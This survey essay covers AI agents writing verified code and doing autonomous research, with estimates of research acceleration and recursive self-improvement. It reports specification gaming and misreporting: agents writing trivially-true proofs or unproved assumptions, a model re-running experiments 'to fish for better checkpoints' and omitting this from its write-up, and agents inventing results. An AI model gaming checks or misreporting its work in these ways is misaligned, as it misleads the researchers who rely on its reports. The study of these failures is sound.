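In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote distributed key-value stores, in which copies of the data on several machines stay coordinated by exchanging messages. The agents developed the code and a proof of its correctness together in small steps, using the Rocq proof checker. They succeeded on all seven specifications, while ordinary coding agents with the same prompt and budget succeeded on two.

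People had previously needed 9 to 12 months to write a proof for one of the seven, and the agents took 10 hours. The agents' first design kept all the data on each machine in one large object, and they got stuck on the proof because it had to consider every key and message at once. They then tried a separate small table for each key, which split the proof into manageable cases. If they had finished the program before starting the proof, they would have had to go back and repair a design that was hard to prove correct.

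| Project | What agents wrote and proved | Source of the specification | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Seven distributed key-value stores | Experts | $106 each on average |
| Lao and Trummer | Programs for 28 types of query | Automatic translation from SQL, the standard database language | $1,675 in total |
| Balasingam and colleagues | Programs for 22 types of query, which also keep stored summaries up to date | Automatic translation from SQL | $335 in total |

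Lao and Trummer also spent $2,833 on a general query engine with 153,000 lines of code, about two-thirds of them specifications and proofs. They compare this with the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, which took about 20 person-years. The programs are too different for the ratio to mean much, but human effort clearly fell by a very large amount.

Their study also gives good evidence that testing alone is not enough. They examined Bespoke OLAP, in which agents write similar query programs but check them only with tests. They built valid databases that broke assumptions in the code and got wrong answers for 16 of the 28 query types. For example, one program allowed at most 64 items per order and gave a wrong answer for an order with 70.

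Most of these failures needed specially built data, and the people looking for them were promoting a rival system. But on one benchmark's original data, a program returned 21 rows instead of 22 because of a currency that the tests had not covered. Software built by people failed too. Version 26.08 of Umbra, a fast research database, returned no rows for a query that should have returned some, though later versions fixed this.

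### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

Zheng and colleagues doubt that stronger models will remove the need for their approach. They argue that ordinary language will stay ambiguous and that data races will still be hard to find among an enormous number of possible execution orders. They also expect more capable agents to cost more per token, exploit subtler gaps in the specification and write faulty code that looks more convincing.

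Recent progress weakens the argument about data races. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collected 849 proof tasks from real systems written in Rust, including operating systems and storage software. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, solved 17% of them with an ordinary coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 94%. Agarwal and colleagues' system later solved 838, or nearly 99%. In an operating-system project, models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished.

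These tasks are easier than verifying a new system, because the program and specification already exist. Many include statements of intermediate results that human experts found useful. Without those statements, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks from the hardest project, at $96 per task. Current models are considerably stronger. Balasingam and colleagues had a cheap model write their proofs, with a stronger one advising it when it got stuck.

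With a formal specification, an agent can prove that no order of steps causes a fault, rather than relying on tests to hit an order that does. This supports the proposal by Zheng and colleagues more than it undermines it, since better models make proof practical without making tests more complete.

None of the three working projects has yet proved the correctness of a fast index that many threads update in shared memory. Zheng and colleagues found their race condition in this kind of design. In Lao and Trummer's project, threads share only data that does not change while a query runs. In JetStream, each verified query runs on a single thread, and the researchers themselves wrote the component that coordinates readers and writers.

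The argument about ambiguity is stronger. A better model might guess more accurately what a user wants, or ask before it starts, but only the user can say how out of date a value may be, as with the cache specification. The prediction that stronger agents will find subtler loopholes is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues offer no measurements to support it.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Suppose the specification for the counter requires only that its value never goes down. A program that loses updates could meet this requirement, since the value still rose from 10 to 11 in the example at the start of this section, and Verus would accept a valid proof that it does. A better specification would require the final value to equal the starting value plus the number of completed increments.

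Agents can also satisfy a good specification in a useless way. In one experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, an agent wrote a data store whose acceptance check rejected every write, so the required property was trivially true. A fixed script now checks for such empty proofs and for steps that an agent has assumed without proving.

With the script, 20 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof, and the other ended without one. Without it, only 7 runs produced a genuine proof, while 9 relied on unproved assumptions and 5 proved something trivial. Specification gaming therefore continues even when a proof checker determines the score.

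JetStream has a similar safeguard. Its programs may decline a query and let the ordinary database answer it, so a program that always declined would never be wrong. The specification therefore limits when a program may decline. For most queries, the translator also uses Verus to check that the specification doesn't accept several answers where SQL allows only one.

GenDB-V lets agents choose how to store the data, which creates another loophole. An agent could discard part of the database and define the remainder as a faithful copy. GenDB-V therefore requires the agent to prove that the same stored data can never represent two different databases. The specification files are read-only, and the system rejects any program that skips a step of its proof.

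Both SQL projects benefit from SQL's already fairly precise meaning. Key-value stores have no equivalent, so someone has to choose and write down the guarantees. An expert took a few days to write six of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues used. Even these omit features that a working store needs, such as recovery from faults and adding or removing machines.

Some software also remains outside the proofs. Both SQL projects rely on the translator, the proof checker and the Rust compiler working correctly. JetStream's proofs also assume that the database reports every change correctly and in the right order. Agents wrote much of the code that passes on those changes, and the researchers tested it but did not prove it correct. If that code missed a change, a verified program could still return an out-of-date answer.

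### Correct but slow

Verus can prove that a program will finish, but in these projects it does not prove how soon. Lao and Trummer therefore let agents try many designs without proofs and verify only the fastest, much as in the two-loop proposal. The resulting programs did well on the database the agents had optimised for. But when the agents built other valid databases to expose weaknesses, 79% of runs were very slow. Most of these runs took more than a second and over ten times as long as the fastest system, or hit the time limit.

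The answers were still correct, but one program, for example, switched to a much slower method when the rows were not sorted by order number. The agents then revised the programs and proofs for 22 types of query, which cost another $1,934. None of the new versions was very slow on those databases, or on 29 others that the researchers had built separately. On the original database, the new versions took 8% longer than the old ones.

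Requiring a proof can also lead agents to choose slower designs. JetStream's tested programs answered queries 584 times faster than DuckDB, a widely used analytical database, while its verified programs were 89 times faster. One verified program was slower than DuckDB. The verified programs used one thread, while DuckDB used 40. But the number of threads explains little of the gap between the tested and verified programs, because the tested programs ran almost as fast on one thread.

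For a query that adds up revenue, the tested program stored running totals for every combination of discount and quantity, so it could answer with a few lookups. But changing one row could alter many totals, which made the program hard to prove correct. The verified program kept separate entries and searched them for each query, which made the proof simpler but each answer slower. It was 32 times faster than DuckDB, while the tested program was 126 times faster.

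Verified code doesn't have to be slower than the alternatives, though. Agarwal and colleagues measured the speed of each candidate during the search, and one of their stores handled up to three times as many operations per second as a published store that people had verified by hand.

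## Handing over the whole cycle, including the idea and the paper

In almost all the projects so far, people chose the problem, and usually also the workloads, the baseline and the wording of the final claim. Several groups have now let agents make some or all of those decisions. Most tested agents on machine-learning research, where a typical project trains or probes a model on a dataset, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well an agent would change a database or an operating system. Their findings about how agents choose and judge experiments are more likely to apply to systems research, because systems researchers also have to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an approach.

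### Four tests that leave more to the agent

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) handed over only the method and the experiments. They chose five papers, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and time series, from 1,387 at leading 2025 conferences. They kept each paper's data, evaluation scripts and baselines but removed its method, and an AI agent had to invent one that beat the baselines. The agent had one GPU for up to 24 hours and a budget of $10 to $20.

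In a February 2026 study, an agent using GPT-5 beat the baselines in one of 15 runs and produced valid results for only 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks. That run, on explaining predictions from time series, also beat the method withheld from the agent, which came from a spotlight paper at a top conference. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test with newer models and much more computing power (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of refining a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with a published technique that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of that technique's improvement, or 15% after allowing for its longer training time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

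In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it started with.

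The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU time and full web access. They had to choose their own data, methods and measures, and write a paper. The original authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the paper on tables 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents only a topic and short guidelines. The agents were Kimi Code (running K2.5), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6). Each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, 117 in all. The experiment, called ResearchArena, cost about $9 per paper. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers would get into a top venue.

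| Test | Who chose the question | Who chose the data and measures | Who chose the method | Who wrote the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | People | People | Agent | No paper required |
| Owen and Bye | People | People | Agent | Agent |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent, within a topic | Agent | Agent | Agent |

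### Ideas

In the shadow evaluation, both sets of authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Epoch tested models on its staff's ordinary work in October. Those models could also generate promising research directions, but they struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

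The agents had more trouble finding a second idea once the first had failed. According to David Africa, who co-wrote the persona paper, each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, it chose a narrower and duller one. An agent can also settle too firmly on its first approach. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent using Qwen3.7-Max that read a paper and correctly explained its data-driven method, but then committed to a physics-based model and dismissed the data-driven alternative.

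Newer models still have this weakness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that models reused existing ideas in research tasks and relied on their first attempts. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On average, Fable 5.2 met 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The best average in October was 65%, so if the two sets of tasks were comparable, the leading score rose 17 points in about a month.

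Borrowed ideas can be useful, as some of the Berkeley searches showed, but readers need to know where they came from. In Epoch's training experiment, Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to. In their write-ups, both models described their techniques at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had used it.

### Designing experiments and changing course

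Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They relied on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. They responded to criticism without much creativity. When AI reviewers objected to an experiment's design, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.
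3. They did not back out of dead ends. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the detector it was looking for could not exist.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
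5. They drifted away from their instructions. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five.

The team then repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one properly. It did find a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. Otherwise, nearly all the same failures appeared.

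The repeat makes a software fault a less likely explanation, but the evidence comes from only two questions. The graders had already answered these questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

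A larger budget would probably not have changed the outcome, since the first two agents left so much of theirs unused. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by giving Codex faster GPUs for its machine-learning topics, and its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

They also inspected all 117 papers by hand, alongside the code and results.

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
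| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Paper does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

Some of these differences reflect how much each agent took on. Kimi Code planned an average of 13.2 experiments per paper, more than it could carry out, and spent only 4.1 hours on each project. Codex planned 5.7 and usually described its work honestly, but many of its papers were explicitly pilot studies. All three agents tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their papers mentioned newer ones.

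### Running the experiments

The agents in the shadow evaluation did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and solved every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw, which a person patched. Before the results came out, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would instead get stuck in a loop of errors.

A complicated idea can be difficult to carry out even for a model that has seen it before. Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the published training technique. Astra rebuilt part of the technique without naming it and got the best score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

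Fable 5's earlier failure is harder to interpret because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. An unrestricted model might have done better.

An agent can also start an experiment correctly but stop too soon. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, has separate categories for agents that test only a few samples and agents that write the scripts but never run them. Both produce working code, so checking only the code would miss these failures.

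### Interpreting the results

In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Similarly, in the IBM routing project, a faulty capacity test seemed to reveal something about the GPUs.

In the shadow evaluation, the agent working on tables made a different kind of mistake when it tested a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

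Random variation can also lead an agent to a false conclusion. In Epoch's training experiment, both Fable 5 and Sol repeated nearly identical runs, which gave even a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Both recognised in their logs that this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the extra runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own.

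The same trick would work on a database benchmark. If a change has no effect and the measured speed varies with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5% above the true average. A reader who saw only that run could easily mistake it for a small improvement.

Kirgis and colleagues found no such behaviour in their two main projects. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. The findings may differ because Epoch's agents had a numerical score to raise, while those in the shadow evaluation had to write a paper. The models and instructions also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether this was the reason.

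Kimi Code's papers in ResearchArena were much less reliable. Some contained invented results or reported baselines the agent had never run. The 77% mismatch rate also covers less serious faults, such as a setting that differs between the text and the code, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the papers contained invented numbers.

### Writing and reviewing the paper

Agents can produce a complete manuscript, but the shadow evaluation's papers were hard to read. Even after the researchers asked for a clearer rewrite, Africa found the persona paper "dense and heavily hedged". Its main text had no figures and it cited 16 works, while the original authors' paper had 15 figures and cited 52 works. Both agents' papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

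ResearchArena's papers did better with an automatic reviewer. Zhang and colleagues first used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript and scores it on the ten-point scale of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45. The team also used it to score 200 human papers submitted to ICLR and estimated that the average submission would get 5.42.

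This near-tie is weak evidence of quality, because the tool barely separates good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted human papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap between the same two groups was 1.52 points when the conference's human reviewers scored them.

The tool's reviews don't include an accept-or-reject decision, so the team also read each review and judged whether it amounted to an acceptance. By that measure, 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted received an accepting review, as did 52% of those it had rejected. Weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%, that comes to roughly 60% of all human submissions, compared with 41% of Claude Code's papers.

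Both agents in the shadow evaluation used the same tool. It recommended accepting early drafts that stricter AI reviewers had criticised, and the agents relied on it too heavily.

Scores fell when reviewers could compare a paper with its code and results. In ResearchArena, the three agents reviewed all the papers this way, and Claude Code's average dropped by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42. The agents were still probably more generous than human reviewers would have been, partly because they gave credit for honesty about negative results. The researchers themselves mainly checked whether the papers were truthful and left novelty to the AI reviewers. The verdict that none of the 117 papers was good enough therefore rests on both human and AI judgement, without a real conference decision.

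The agents' own reviewers did better in the shadow evaluation. Over about 15 rounds of revision they never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they listed the serious problems among many small ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. It is also unclear how well these reviewers can recognise good work, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

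Conferences have accepted a few papers written by AI. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop, and the main ACL conference accepted a paper from another system, Zochi. People helped to prepare Zochi's manuscript and answer its reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected in a second review.

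### The systems topics

Three of ResearchArena's 13 topics are in or close to systems research: operating-system design, compiler optimisation, and data integration and cleaning. They account for 27 of the papers. One of those papers, by Claude Code, studied whether running a compiler's optimisation steps a second time changes anything.

Zhang and colleagues grouped these topics with two others that needed no GPU, causal learning and probabilistic methods. In this group, 18 of the 45 papers (40%) had too little experimental evidence, compared with 56% of the papers on GPU topics. A slightly larger share departed from their plans (27% compared with 22%). When the AI reviewers had access to the code, they scored all three agents 0.03 to 0.50 points higher on the topics that needed no GPU. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the experiments were simpler to run and check.

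The 117 projects may have been simple partly because the agents avoided the difficult part of systems work. Every program was written in Python or as a shell script. The Linux kernel is written mostly in C, so the papers on operating systems probably studied small models or simulations instead of changing a real system. An agent that had to modify and boot a kernel would face the installation problems that made most attempts in DeployBench fail.

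OpenAI's own figures also suggest that low-level software remains difficult. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents could finish, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models and is a common subject of systems research. These figures may soon be out of date. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

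Many systems projects aim to improve a known measure, such as latency or cost, so an agent has fewer chances to choose poor data or declare a weak result sufficient than it does with the questions in the shadow evaluation. ResearchGym is a closer comparison for those projects. Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that its format, which removes the published method and keeps the original tests, could also cover compiler and database tuning.

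## What partial automation does to the pace of research

Suppose a systems project takes 20 weeks and AI makes some of the work ten times faster. The researcher still has to do the rest at the old speed. If p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, the speed-up for the whole project is

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer architects use to predict how much a program will gain from extra processors.

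In the Berkeley group's survey of PhD students, algorithm design and evaluation took 41.6% of the time. With p at 0.416, the formula gives these results:

| Speed-up of the two stages | Speed-up of the project | Length of the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.26 | 15.8 weeks |
| 10 times | 1.60 | 12.5 weeks |
| 100 times | 1.70 | 11.8 weeks |
| They take no time at all | 1.71 | 11.7 weeks |

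Going from 10 times to 100 times faster saves less than a week, so a better search framework soon stops making much difference to the length of a project. The limit of 1.71 is only as accurate as the survey, and it would be 2.5 for someone who spends 60% of a project on these two stages.

### Raising the limit

Agents can now also do much of the work of building simulators and test environments. How much this speeds up a project depends on the share of the project that work takes up. The shares below are invented.

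| Further share of project time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if s is 10 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 1.87 | 2.07 |
| 20% | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| 30% | 2.81 | 3.52 |

Each extra 10% raises the limit more than the one before. The first adds 0.35 and the third adds 0.92, because the same saving is a larger share of the remaining time. But a researcher who lets an agent write the simulator still has to decide what it should model and then check the results, so only part of this stage speeds up.

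Delegation also creates work, such as writing prompts, running the pipeline and reading the output. If this work takes 10% of the original project time, the speed-up at s = 10 falls from 1.60 to 1.38. If it takes more than about 37%, the project takes longer than it would without AI. Overheads that large can occur. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* describes a ten-day project in which running the pipeline took more than half of the researcher's time.

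### Cheap code and slow tests

Writing code now takes much less time. Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so Claude ported an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day.

A port is a favourable case because the old program shows what the new one should do. A new database index has no existing program to match, and someone has to measure whether it is faster. Zheng and colleagues used agents to build data systems, and evaluating each candidate on a standard key-value benchmark with different numbers of threads took about four hours. The whole search took weeks. At four hours each, the 11 days of the Bun port would be enough to evaluate 66 candidates.

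Testing many candidates can make a project longer. At four hours each, 500 candidates take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks of continuous testing. In the 20-week example, this would replace the 8.3 weeks originally spent on design and evaluation. The project would then take 23.6 weeks, although it would explore far more designs than a person could.

Testing each candidate under fewer conditions would shorten the search but give the agent less information about what to try next. Zheng and colleagues do not expect stronger models to solve this. A better model may need fewer attempts, but the database would take just as long to warm up and reach steady performance in each one.

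Zheng and colleagues' proposed pre-critic, which screens candidates before the benchmark, could save a lot of time. Suppose 10 of the 500 candidates are real improvements, and the pre-critic rejects 80% of the poor candidates and 20% of the good ones. It would pass 98 poor candidates and 8 good ones. Testing these 106 would take about two and a half weeks, instead of 12 weeks for all 500. As with the quick test in a cascade, the two rejected improvements might include the best design. They leave open whether a language model can judge candidates reliably, and how it should handle uncertain cases.

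They also warn that one of these searches can use billions of tokens. If a million tokens cost $5, two billion would cost $10,000. The Berkeley group's early case studies had a $20 limit, but most of them changed only a small piece of code. Zheng and colleagues complain that much published work reports how well the final system performs without making clear how much it cost to find.

### Running several projects at once

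The researcher can work on something else during the 12-week search. In the example, each project needs 11.7 weeks of a person's attention instead of 20. Someone who works 48 weeks a year could then finish 4.1 projects a year instead of 2.4, even though each one takes 23.6 weeks from start to finish.

Output rises by 71%, the same as the limit from the formula, because the researcher's time still runs out first. Time on the test machines is nearly as scarce, since four projects a year with 12-week searches would keep one set of machines busy for almost the whole year. Two researchers sharing that set would soon be waiting for each other.

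The parallel searches that the Berkeley group ran over the summer worked in a similar way. On separate machines, all eleven searches could have finished in half a day instead of about 42 hours, although no single search would have run faster.

### The load on reviewers

More finished projects mean more papers to review. If a paper needs four reviews of five hours each, the researcher in the example used to create 48 hours of reviewing a year and now creates 82. The field would have the same number of reviewers, so each would have to spend 71% more time reviewing or read less carefully. Papers written entirely by agents would add to the load without adding reviewers. The 117 papers in the ResearchArena experiment cost about $9 each to produce, much less than the 20 hours of expert time needed to review one.

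Checking results is especially slow in systems research. A reviewer who wants to repeat a measurement has to install the software, find suitable hardware and perhaps run a four-hour test. AI reviewers could help, but the one used in ResearchArena gave accepted and rejected human-written papers nearly the same scores.

A sudden increase in research output can require a lot of checking, as happened recently in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made more corrections later that month. OpenAI had supplied formal, computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, but most systems papers have nothing equivalent for their measurements.

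Review could plausibly become a bottleneck at systems conferences, but Brooker's forecast of a hundred times more papers and Demirbas's warning about human attention are predictions, not evidence that it already has. Better evidence would be a comparison of submissions, hours per review and missed errors at conferences such as SOSP and VLDB before and after agents became common.

### OpenAI's figures

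A company can use an improvement without waiting for a conference to accept it. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. The count includes agents working at the same time and the subagents that they start. In *Fortune*, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output", but it measures only how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a fix that fails adds a full workday to the total, and a slower agent would add even more.

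The other September measures have similar problems. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. Agents succeeded at more of their tasks, but an AI classifier judged whether they had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

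OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. The formula predicts the same shift. When design and evaluation become ten times faster, the other stages' share of the project rises from 58.4% to 93%.

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in November 2026. The table combines figures from the September post, from The Rundown AI and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

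| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-workdays per researcher each day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 |
| Value of the median researcher's daily use | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| Success without help, tasks of two to four human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The value of agent use roughly quadrupled in two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The figures use public list prices, so they also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

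The success rates are more relevant, but they may reflect researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, as OpenAI acknowledges, as well as improvement in the agents. The rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate. But according to EconoTimes, the 25% counts only successes without human intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that agents completed with some help.

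An agent that succeeds 46% of the time may save less than 46% of a researcher's time, because checking its work also takes time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that takes three hours by hand, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times faster. At a 25% success rate, the average is 2.75 hours, and the gain almost vanishes. If checking took more than 45 minutes at that rate, it would be quicker not to use the agent at all. This calculation is pessimistic because a failed attempt may still contain useful work.

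OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents have built their working habits around agents.

Extra people also do not help with every kind of work. A team that gains six colleagues can run more experiments, but it may not get from one idea to the next any sooner. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter measure called serial labour acceleration. A value of 4 means that AI help is worth as much to a company as having all its technical staff work four times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings, without AI. According to the post,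 a fourfold acceleration at Anthropic is very unlikely.

In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one commenter objects to measures such as the share of work done by AI, because AI also changes what work a company does. When experiments become easier to run, for example, researchers run some they would previously have skipped. AI agents may do most of that extra work, but the company would have lost little without it.

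### Whether the gains compound

Computer systems research could contribute to a feedback loop. Better schedulers and serving software let the same computers train and test more AI models, and better models can then find further improvements to the software. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split over the growing use of AI in AI research as a whole. Some observers see it as a sign of full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

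In an early example of the first step, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling policy that improved utilization across Google's computers by 0.7%, according to Cheng and colleagues. That is like adding seven machines to every thousand, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale. But if all the extra capacity went to AI research and progress rose in proportion, a year's progress would arrive only about two and a half days early.

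Whether such a gain compounds depends on how much further improvement it leads to. If each gain leads to another that is half as large, the total is 0.7% + 0.35% + 0.175% and so on, which never exceeds 1.4%. In general, if each gain is r times the previous one and r is less than 1, a first gain of g leads to a total of g/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

For a scheduler, r is probably well below 1. If machines are already busy 80% of the time, even a perfect scheduler could get only 25% more out of them, and the easiest improvements usually come first. Each turn of the loop also takes time, because someone has to train a new model before it can look for the next improvement. Other systems work, such as redesigning the software that runs AI models, may have more room for improvement, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at this kind of coding without help only a quarter of the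 time.

The evidence is stronger that AI speeds up AI development as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

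The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Research can speed up without compounding. Helpful tools could double the rate of progress once and leave it there. Progress would compound if it produced better tools that raised the rate again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this may happen soon. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Mowshowitz points out that METR found no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less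 than a year away. Mowshowitz also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

The best argument for compounding is that the share of work AI can speed up is growing. The limit is 1.71 only while that share, p, stays at 0.416. It rises to 10 if p reaches 0.9, and to 100 if p reaches 0.99. There are signs that AI is also starting to contribute to the choice of ideas. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at generating ideas.

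In the same interviews, people also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". If judgement improves much more slowly than coding, p will stop rising well before it reaches 1, and the remaining human work will limit the pace of research. Computing power could also limit it, because testing even a perfect idea takes machine time. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months, but notes that significant disagreement remains.

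Safety could become another limit. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. OpenAI's experience suggests that partial restrictions may not slow research much. In August 2026, the company limited work on its Astra model to more secure environments, and the processors assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers moved about 85% of that capacity to other models, so the total they used hardly changed.
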